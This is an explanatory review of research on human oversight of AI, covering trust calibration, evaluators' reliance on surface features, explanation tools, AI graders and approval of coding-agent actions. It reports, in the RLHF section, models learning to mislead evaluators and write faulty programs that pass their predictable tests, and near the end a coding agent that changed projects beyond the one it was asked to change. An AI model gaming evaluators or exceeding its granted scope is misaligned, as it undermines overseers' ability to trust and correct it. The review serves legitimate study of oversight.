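In the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants ended up wrong on 120 occasions where the model had also been wrong, and on about 103 where it had been right. This shows why sorting people into those who trust AI too much and those who trust it too little fails. Participants lacked a way to tell the two kinds of question apart, so general encouragement to trust the model more would have reduced errors where it was right but increased them where it was wrong. A warning to be sceptical would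 have done the reverse.

The relative skill of the people and the AI helps predict which mistake will be more common. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI generally did better than either alone when the people were more skilled than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled. People who don't know enough to check an answer also don't know enough to tell when they should leave it alone. The law students are a partial exception. The assistant was better than they were on every requirement, yet when they used it they did at least as well as the assistant alone, probably because they could open the evidence for each recommendation with one click and it needed little interpretation.

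How the AI presents its answer could matter too. The radiologists and fact-checkers saw bare probabilities and gave them too little weight overall. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers read fluent arguments and grew more confident in wrong answers as they looked into them. The experiments described here can't establish that people defer more to prose than to numbers, because none gave the same people the same advice in both forms, and the subject, expertise and time to think also varied.

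Agarwal and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the results on under-use. They calculate that in radiology the best arrangement leaves most cases to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom shows a radiologist the AI's prediction. They tested the idea directly in fact-checking. The amended research plan for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) called for 2,000 people to judge eight claims under each of several arrangements. The best arrangement let the AI decide whenever it was confident and passed the uncertain claims to people together with its estimate. Hiding the estimate from those people made no measurable difference. The researchers also estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would still receive a substantial though much smaller share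 of the claims, but the combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model exactly as they did to one from the older model.

This may be good advice for sorting statements or X-rays, but it is incomplete as a plan for oversight because it assumes the AI's confidence is calibrated, which overseers are supposed to check. If a model is sometimes confidently wrong, because of a flaw in its training or because somebody has learned to fool it, those errors will get through because no person reviews the confident cases. A company could have people check a random sample of these cases without seeing the AI's answer. This would reduce accuracy somewhat on the sampled cases while the AI is behaving well, but it would give the company a chance of noticing when the AI no longer is.

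## Experiments on whether evaluators respond to surface features or substance

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study tended to grow more confident in the AI's wrong answers while researching them. Someone who can't establish whether an answer is right has to judge it by something else, and its *surface features* are the easiest to see. These are properties of an output, such as length, layout, tone, fluency or quotations, that a person can notice without checking whether the output is correct. If people accept answers based on these features, an AI can win more approval without getting more answers right.

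### Comparing what predicts correctness with what predicts acceptance

To test whether evaluators respond to surface features or substance, researchers need a set of AI outputs, a record of which ones people accepted, and a reliable way of knowing which were correct. They measure features of each output, such as its word count or whether it contains quotation marks, and compare how well each feature predicts correctness with how well it predicts acceptance. If a feature predicts acceptance but has little relation to correctness, people are probably giving it too much weight.

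A link between length and acceptance doesn't alone show that evaluators are responding to length rather than substance, because longer answers may be better. In an invented example, two overseers each compare 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has exactly one right answer, which is the longer one in 60 pairs. Both overseers choose the longer answer 80 times.

| | Chooses the longer answer when it is right (60 pairs) | Chooses the longer answer when it is wrong (40 pairs) | Right choices out of 100 |
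|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| Second overseer | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The first overseer chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and would be right more often if she always chose it. The second also chooses the longer answer 80% of the time, but she gets 80 pairs right. Length may still mislead her a little, since she chose the longer answer in every pair she got wrong. A researcher who recorded only lengths and choices could not distinguish the two overseers.

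### Explanations in a quiz tournament

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played with 16 AI agents. The agents came from an open competition and used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and short explanations, and then chose a final answer. Over 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. An agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

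Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. Software calculated 49 of them, including length, the presence of quotation marks and the share of words that also appeared in the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight, which included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. The researchers tried to use each feature on its own to predict whether the agent's answer was correct and, separately, which of two explanations the players chose.

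The best predictors of correctness were mostly GPT-4o's ratings. Its ratings for understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy and its ratings for coherent reasoning with 72%, but ratings of this kind predicted the players' choices little better than chance. Quotation marks (70%), similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question (66%) and word overlap (63%) predicted those choices better, but were weak signals of correctness. This suggests that even experts chose explanations partly by how they looked.

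The 76% and the 70% have different baselines. Guessing that every agent was right would be correct about 59% of the time, while guessing which of two explanations a team chose would be correct half the time. The 76% is therefore 17 percentage points better than guessing, and the 70% is 20 points better. GPT-4o may also have known the answers to some of the questions. If so, its rating of an explanation's "understanding" would partly reflect whether the answer was right, which players could not have learned from the text.

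A larger problem is that Gor and colleagues measured correctness across all the agents' answers but measured choice only where players picked between two. When players revised an answer and could not simply follow two agreeing agents, they were right about 85% of the time, at least on questions where someone had proposed the right answer. If the choices in the feature analysis were similar, a feature that predicts 70% of them should point to the right answer roughly 64% of the time (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15). This assumes that one of the two answers is right and that players are equally accurate whether or not the feature predicts their choice. Quotation marks may therefore have been a better guide to correctness in the choices players faced than across all the agents' answers.

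The players' own discussions also suggest that explanations mattered less than the feature analysis implies. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. In the 307 revisions where they had no agreement between agents to follow, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75% and on an explanation in 10%. Players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them. But a player who recognises the right answer may choose it regardless of its explanation, which may happen to quote the question.

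Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature that ranked high on both lists. It predicted correctness with 74% accuracy. Its link with players' choices was probably modest, because GPT-4o's ratings as a group predicted those choices with only 44 to 58% accuracy. In one match, an agent gave the same answer as the team with 95% confidence, while a second agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, trusted the second agent's citation more, and correctly switched. Gor and colleagues also report that appropriate switching was 12% more common when explanations referred to specific evidence. They recommend that explanations cite evidence, which is also the idea behind tools that show evidence without a verdict. But they acknowledge that their results are correlational, and agents may find it easier to cite evidence on questions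 they can answer.

Agreement between an agent and the team was another cue that players could notice without checking anything. When the team's first answer was wrong and one agent shared it while the other had the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with 2.0% when neither agent confirmed the mistake. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The 64.5% figure comes from only 31 cases, though, and a team that sees two votes for its answer and one against has some reason to keep it.

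This experiment is the most directly relevant to assisted oversight of those on surface features, because skilled people were judging AI answers and explanations with something at stake. Practice may also have helped. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds, although the themes of the questions also changed from round to round.

### Length and number of references

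Studies in which people rate chatbot answers without AI help have much larger samples. For PRISM, a public dataset, participants reported in late 2023 how important qualities such as factuality, fluency and safety were to them in AI answers. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer out of 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these rated answers, covering 1,396 participants and 21 models.

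The analysis compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had never asked about it. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, 3.7 points higher for similarity to the prompt, and 1.9 points higher for use of lists and headings. Answers with refusals or disclaimers tended to be rated lower. Length still mattered, though apparently less, when participants later compared two answers from the same model.

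Participants may have had good reason to prefer longer answers. The median answer was only 57 words, so a longer one could easily have been more useful. In their written comments, 24% of participants made at least one detectable request for more length or detail, and 7% made one for something shorter. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, which suggests they were aware of their preference. The survey gave participants no chance to mention length, so it doesn't show that they denied caring about it.

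Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been mistaken, or this may be true of 57-word answers. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, because they did not check the answers' accuracy. Their text-based measure of factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, which a fabricated answer can contain as easily as a true one. The analysis therefore can't show whether the features that predict acceptance also predict correctness.

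The same problem affects the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded. On average, participants who said a quality mattered more to them did not detectably give more weight to the text measure designed for it. Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of how well each model did on each quality. With this change, people who cared more about a quality favoured models that others thought were strong on it. Much of the gap may therefore come from poor measures of the qualities.

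*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study of longer answers, describes evaluators who treated length and the number of references as signs of quality even when the content was poor. Three evaluators, all members of the research team, judged answers from four chatbots to 23 prompts over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. In the first round they scored each answer on a long list of criteria, such as correctness, depth, relevance and bias. In the second they answered questions that did not name the criteria, and in the third they reported errors in answers to prompts about things such as a UNESCO charter and a summit that did not exist.

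On one prompt about passengers' rights, the longest answer had 1,551 words and the shortest had 386, but the quality of the information didn't differ to match. In the third round, Gemini correctly stated that the UNESCO charter didn't exist but then listed changes drawn from other documents, and none of the three evaluators reported this. The evaluators also merged the criteria into a few broad impressions of completeness, clarity and natural style. For example, their comments under "correctness" concerned depth, bias or consistency. One evaluator gave a chatbot's answer about a train journey the minimum score for relevance, another gave it the middle score and the third gave it the maximum.

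Two colleagues identified these patterns by reading the scores and comments, but three evaluators from one research group are too few to show how common the patterns are. The form may also have caused some of the merging. An answer can be incorrect because it is out of date, and evaluators who see only questions in the second round, without the names of the criteria, have little way to keep the criteria separate. Still, Oliveira and colleagues provide evidence that PRISM lacks, because they read the answers and found errors that the evaluators had missed. Their study gives stronger evidence that evaluators can miss mistakes in a long, well-referenced answer than that they miss them because of its length.

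PRISM offers a larger test of whether people merge criteria. Across its 21 models, the average correlation between perceived qualities was 0.92, so models that participants found factual also tended to seem helpful, fluent and creative. This could be because people form one general impression of each model, or because good models are good at most things. But participants did keep some distinctions, since the match between what they valued and the models they favoured disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with opinions about a different quality.

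Neither study gave evaluators AI help, so they apply to assisted oversight only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because many oversight tools give evaluators more text to judge, and a critique or a list of quotations can look thorough just because it is long. A good tool could instead make the substance so easy to check that length no longer matters.

### Accurate explanations that don't help

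*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) changed the explanation while keeping the AI the same, which allows firmer conclusions about cause. "Trust junk" is explanatory material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping people assess it. The researchers built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam for lawyers and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates in a historical dataset, while predicting that everyone would pass was right for 94.8%.

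The experiment randomly assigned 83 online participants to three groups. All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note that computer scientists had developed the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw those statistics, charts of how each candidate compared with others, and short profiles of similar past candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

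When participants predicted the candidates' results themselves, the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It was also more likely to make an error by following the model. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group shown the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 participants wrote that they had noticed a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

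The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. Participants who saw the least information rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in both other groups. Answers to questions about gender bias, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects, so these results neither establish nor rule out a wider change in perceived fairness.

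The extra material that Correll and colleagues call irrelevant has no bearing on the model's fairness, but some of it may help with the participants' main task of predicting whether a candidate will pass. They may sensibly look at how similar candidates did. They may also sensibly follow the model more after learning that it is 93.7% accurate, unless they know that most candidates pass. The accuracy statistics alone did not increase agreement, though, so they probably don't explain the difference. The results on trust are stronger evidence of a mistake, because a fuller display gave people no better reason to trust this particular model.

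The experiment is fairly directly relevant to assisted oversight, because developers offer such displays to help people scrutinise models. The participants were members of the public who had only eight cases to examine, but data scientists have also over-trusted explanation tools.

In another experiment on explanations, people attended to substance but may have answered the wrong question about it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people images of trespassers near railway tracks, together with a simulated AI's decision about whether each scene was dangerous. To explain the decision, the screen displayed five other images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If all five shared a feature with the original, such as the person's distance from the tracks, this implied that the AI had used that feature, whereas variation in the feature implied that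 the AI had ignored it.

Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 on each of 128 trials. They gave higher ratings when the five images matched the original in distance (60.1 against 48.5), the direction the person faced (58.4 against 50.2) and what the person was doing (57.4 against 51.2). They should also have given higher ratings when the backgrounds varied, because an AI that relies on scenery may fail when the scenery changes, but ratings hardly differed between matching and varied backgrounds (55.0 against 53.6). Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, although an instruction video had warned everyone that overly similar images could mean the AI would not cope with new scenes.

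Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced a hard question with an easier one, a tendency psychologists call substitution. Participants may have judged which features matter to danger instead of whether the AI represented danger properly. The background doesn't matter to danger, which would explain why they ignored it. In an earlier study by Müller, people similarly marked down an AI for missing pedestrians in danger, even though they knew its job was to detect people, not to assess danger.

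The experiment didn't test substitution against other explanations, so it remains an interpretation. Participants may not have realised that a repeated background meant the AI was using it. They may also have liked a constant background because it made other differences easier to see. When the five images varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, which indifference to the background doesn't explain. Asking participants separately which features the AI had used and which it ought to use would help distinguish these explanations.

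The result matters for people who use explanations to find hidden faults in a model, although the participants were novices and both the AI and its explanations were simulated. Advice to ignore surface features would not have helped the participants, because they already ranked the features sensibly, with distance above direction and action. But an overseer also has to notice when the AI uses something that she would rightly disregard.

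### Training a model on people's approval

Mistakes in evaluation can grow if an AI learns from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

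None of the evaluators had AI assistance. The 35 who evaluated the question-answering model had three minutes to choose between two answers. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read its roughly 3,700 words. The ten who evaluated programs were computing and engineering students. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

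Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that learned from general chatbot preferences and once with ratings of similar answers. Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after training, but the proportion of correct outputs barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
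|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. These increases can't reflect a reasonable preference for better answers, as the PRISM results on length might, because Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were wrong.

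In their comments, evaluators pointed to selective or invented evidence and to arguments that were consistent but false. The mechanism is clearest in the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. The model learned to write partly faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators tried. These evaluators were checking substance, but their tests were so predictable that the model could learn to pass them without writing correct programs.

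Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not determine which answer was right. The AI in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which by their estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, although their paper had not mentioned this.

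Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using complete passages, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, and they no longer saw the reward increase without a gain in correctness. That pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again, so missing text can't fully explain it. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They still consider it plausible that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people.

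Their criticism is about how the outputs came about, and does not affect the finding that people under time pressure accepted more of the wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment had an oversight tool, so it is unknown whether one would have protected them. An automatic check of extracts against the source, like the one in Worledge and colleagues' court assistant, would catch an invented quotation but not a genuine one taken out of context.

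## Graders, tutors and data scientists observed at work

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers defined the task and knew the right answers. At work, people often have to decide for themselves what checking an AI involves, and two overseers with the same accuracy may have understood the job differently. Researchers can learn how people understand the job by watching them and asking them to explain what they are doing. But such studies are usually small, seldom count errors, and depend on how researchers interpret what people said. They also vary in how closely they resemble real work. Of the people observed in the studies below, only a group of university tutors were doing their actual job.

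### Regrading the test by hand

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with four groups of three people, two groups of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. All twelve had graded in their own subject before, but almost never with AI. They received 41 printed answers to each of two exercises, with a sample solution and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given. They had 20 minutes to check the points. Afterwards they discussed how they had done the checking, and in a second session they designed a better interface on paper.

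Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. This left them less than 15 seconds per answer. All four groups later judged the approach inefficient, and some participants said they had felt frustrated, stressed, bored or useless.

In discussion, they came up with ways to check only some of the answers. They could check borderline cases, where a harsh AI grade might make a student fail, or unusual answers and scores of zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. They also wanted to learn the AI's weaknesses and concentrate on those, or to check whatever was quickest or most fun. These are guesses about where the errors are, and the study does not report how many errors any approach would catch.

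Full regrading is a misuse only if it departs from an intended strategy, but the researchers had asked participants to look for strategies instead of giving them one. They also gave contradictory instructions, telling participants "Your job is to grade a test" and then that the AI had already done the grading and "you only need to check it". Checking could itself have two aims, to establish whether the system graded validly and to find its errors.

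Finding every student with a wrong grade requires checking every answer, but a random sample is enough to judge the AI grader. An overseer who regrades 20 of the 82 answers, chosen at random, and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that at most ten of the 82 grades are wrong. None of the groups' alternatives was a random sample, so none would have given a reliable estimate of the AI's error rate.

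The materials also made it hard to check a grade without redoing it. The researchers had told o4-mini to return only points, so participants had no reasoning to examine. In one programming exercise, a function keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches 5. It stops only if the number is odd and at least 5, because even numbers skip past 5 and go on forever. One answer was that the function stops for every number from 5 upwards and runs forever for every number below 5. The AI gave this zero points out of two. The second half of the answer is true but incomplete, so to check the grade, participants had to decide for themselves whether it deserved a point.

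Regrading can produce a more independent judgement than a quick check. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment stayed close to a wrong grade when they started from it. The workshop participants could see the AI's points on the sheet, though, so their own grades may not have been fully independent. Full regrading saves no labour, and it was unworkable in the 20 minutes the participants had, but it is a defensible form of oversight for a university that owes each student a correct grade and can pay for the time.

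The researchers may have made participants more likely to conclude that regrading was a waste of time. In the written introduction to the workshop, they said the evidence shows that people cannot improve the accuracy of AI systems. In the instructions that followed, they asked participants to consider whether their first strategy would be efficient and enjoyable.

The more useful result is what participants said they lacked. The researchers grouped their requests into four needs:

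- to understand their role and responsibilities
- to understand what the AI does well or badly and how it reaches a grade
- to contribute something meaningful
- to have contact with other overseers, and with the AI as a kind of colleague

One psychologist thought it would have been easier to switch from grading to overseeing if the group had known more about the system. Another knew the job was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had brought back "old habits of grading exams". In their paper designs, two groups therefore left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. One group also wanted a chatbot with a human name and appearance, which the researchers warn could bias an overseer's judgement. Nobody has tested whether these designs help people catch more errors.

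How people felt about the work also depended on which errors they looked for. A computer science student who checked tests with full marks disliked taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better time. If overseers generally prefer raising grades to lowering them, grades that are too generous will go uncorrected more often than grades that are too harsh. The Greek teachers did correct less of the error when the suggested grade was too lenient, but that experiment didn't test whether this preference was the reason.

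### Eight tutors over a semester

Some of the same researchers then studied people who oversaw an AI as part of their regular job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students worked through weekly exercises with a chat assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify anything the assistant had done wrong and write how it should have behaved. A researcher observed twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in workshops after six and twelve weeks.

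The workload was manageable, and the tutors felt free to do the work in their own way. They complained mainly that it was repetitive, that it cut them off from the students and that they couldn't see what their comments achieved. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also mentioned the task less and less in the weekly meetings, a change that an hour-long study could not have detected.

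The tutors were right to doubt their influence. Their comments changed nothing for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments before letting them affect the assistant. However carefully the tutors read, they lacked causal power over the assistant's behaviour, which is one of the four conditions for effective oversight.

They were also unsure what counted as a mistake. The designers had specified the procedure but not the standard for judging the assistant. One tutor said that commenting felt "like giving an opinion", and later noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this problem. How much a hint should give away, for example, is a teaching question that somebody responsible for the course has to answer. Until then, each tutor sets their own standard,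 and nobody can say how many errors the tutors miss.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Seven valued the control |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show each other a conversation with a comment | Created what one called "a sense of community" |
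| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | One valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Kept a conversation for another time | One used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a conversation | One used it to correct the AI instead |
| New instructions for the assistant | Asked for shorter explanations and less revealing hints, based on the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but doubts about impact remained |

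After the changes, mastery scores rose for every tutor but one, whose score stayed the same. Before the changes, only one tutor's score had risen between the fifth and ninth weeks, so practice alone is not an obvious explanation. Tutors praised the contact with colleagues in discussion, but all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before. They also rated it somewhat less tolerable. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact made tutors notice how little they had, and that end-of-semester pressure may have made the work harder to bear.

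The study had no control group, so it cannot establish that the changes caused any improvement. All eight tutors received all six changes at about the same time, so even a real effect could have come from any of the six. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new interface. Giving it to half of them first would have helped a little, but eight people is a very small sample, and those with peer sharing would have had fewer colleagues to share with.

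The rise in mastery is also weaker evidence of improved skill than the word "mastery" suggests. The score was based on three questions about whether the task showed tutors how well they were doing, whether they received feedback from the team and whether they had clear goals. Receiving a lot of feedback should raise the second answer almost automatically. The study didn't measure whether tutors became better at spotting bad replies.

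Some tutors found the work more rewarding because they enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like has a less independent basis for criticising the assistant.

### Data scientists reading charts of a model

The tutors had no agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. Data scientists who inspect a predictive model may know what faults to look for, but they still have to recognise them in their tools' output. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of two widely used tools for explaining models, was an early demonstration of how data scientists can miss these faults.

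The first tool builds a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, such as age or education, so a chart can show directly how the prediction changes with age. The second, SHAP, explains models too complex to read this way. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

In an invented example, a model gives an average person a 20% chance of having a high income. For one woman, the figure rises to 30% if the model considers only her education, 40% if it considers only her occupation, and 60% if it considers both. Education adds 10 percentage points if considered first and 20 if considered second, so its score is the average, 15. Occupation adds 20 or 30, so its score is 25. The two scores add up to the 40-point gap between the model's prediction for her and its prediction for an average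 person. Education's score of 15 is neither a predicted chance of high income nor evidence that education causes high income.

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a task that used American census data from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from the company explored the data and the model with one of the two tools and answered questions about each problem. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if a participant showed any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing.

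| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Several labels meant the same kind of federal job | 1 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

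A data scientist could recognise the last two problems from general experience. Participants identified the four faults planted in the data in only 11 of 44 chances, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The false ages made so many high earners appear to be 38 that the model predicted high incomes at that age, and the chart showed a spike there. The tool had worked correctly, and the spike should have prompted people to check the data. But one participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others only partly understood the tool but trusted it because it was public and popular. Two participants used it too little, one because the charts came with no interpretation and the other because the scores were unclear.

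Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the two other kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or people's actual income category.

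About half the respondents saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it measurably less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model more ready than not. Some used the charts as intended, including one who asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Those who were suspicious of the model or wanted more tests tended to argue against using it.

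People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. They were also slightly less confident that the explanations were reasonable (r = −0.17, about 3% of the variance), though the paper calls this correlation strong. These analyses were exploratory. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding.

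Neither part of the study had a group without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts made people worse at finding faults. People with only the raw data might have noticed even fewer. The survey respondents also couldn't explore the data themselves, and they faced no consequences for recommending a bad model. The evidence on how well people understood the charts is stronger, because respondents had to describe what the charts meant in their own words.

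All participants had access to a tutorial that explained the charts and outlined the mathematics, so a written explanation is not enough. Someone can know what an axis means without knowing that a strange spike is a reason to inspect the data. The study can't show whether a tutorial with practice at finding faults in the data would have worked better.

### Whether the intended use was realistic

Data scientists might want to know whether a feature's data were processed incorrectly, or whether the model relies on a misleading pattern. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that they have no clear idea how to learn this from SHAP, and cites an earlier evaluation that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. A SHAP score can show that age raised a prediction, but not whether the recorded age was real,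 so anyone using SHAP to find bad data has to investigate further outside the tool.

The scores can also be a poor guide to the model. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes testing this by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM matches the complex model's accuracy, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that dataset, but if it falls short, users should be wary. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the GAM was right for 90.7% of test cases and the model explained by SHAP for 90.4%. By this test the SHAP scores were probably sound, so bad explanations are unlikely to have caused the misunderstandings. The accuracy gap is usually much larger on images and text, where a user who has learned to read the charts perfectly could still be misled unless she also knows to run the test.

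Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They found that practitioners use explanations with one another, whereas designers often picture one person checking one model. Some people build models, others look for faults in them, and others use the results. Explanations help them compare their understanding and build trust in one another as well as in the model. This use is legitimate, but it can conflict with checking. Some of Kaur and colleagues' respondents built a plausible story around the charts and planned to use it to persuade a customer that the model was ready. Once a chart has helped a team agree, the team may have less reason to keep looking for faults.

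### Criteria that change during grading

Developers who build products on language models increasingly use another model to grade the outputs, and then have to check the grader. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for this. EvalGen suggests criteria for a good output and writes several candidate graders, either as short programs or as instructions for a language model. The user grades a sample of outputs by hand, and the tool selects the candidates that best match those grades.

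Users in a qualitative study generally supported the tool, but they did not start with settled criteria. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs users had seen, so it may be unrealistic to ask them to write a complete standard in advance, as many evaluation schemes do.

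An invented example shows how this can mislead a tool that learns from a user's grades. A developer grades 40 chatbot answers, whose only fault is that half cite no source. She passes all of the first 20, then decides that an answer without a source should fail, and fails ten of the next 20. One candidate grader passes everything, so it agrees with 30 of her grades. Another fails every answer without a source. It disagrees with ten of her early grades, so it also agrees with 30, and the tool has no basis for choosing the one she now wants. If she regrades the first 20 by her new rule, the second grader agrees with all 40 grades and the first with only 20.

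People can therefore change their criteria and still be using a tool as intended, and the tool can allow for this by prompting them to revisit their early grades. But the new criteria may not always be better. The developer may have discovered what her customers need, or she may have become used to the model's habits and stopped noticing a fault. Regrading makes her judgements consistent but doesn't show which of these happened. To test whether the outputs are shifting people's standards, a company could have several people grade the same answers in different random orders and compare their final criteria.

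## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

Someone who grades chatbot answers can change her criteria and regrade the earlier ones. A developer can't take back permission for a command that has already deleted a file. Most coding agents therefore pause before some actions and wait for her decision. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

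1. The developer opens the agent in a project folder and gives it a task.
2. The agent's language model proposes an action, such as reading a file, changing it or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).
3. The program that runs the agent compares the proposal with its rules. It carries out some actions at once. For others it stops and displays the command or the file change.
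4. The developer approves the action, refuses it, or gives standing permission, which lets similar actions go ahead without another request.
5. The model receives the result and proposes its next action.

Default approval rules differ between products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, lists Anthropic's Claude Code as read-only by default. It needs explicit approval to edit files or run commands, unless the user turns on automatic approval. The user can stop it at any time in either mode.

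The intended strategy is for the developer to work out, before approving an action, what it will do, whether it fits the task she set, and whether she could undo it. The pause for approval gives her time to think but doesn't make her use it, unlike cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice.

Giving standing permission is harder for a developer than approving a single action, because she has to foresee actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

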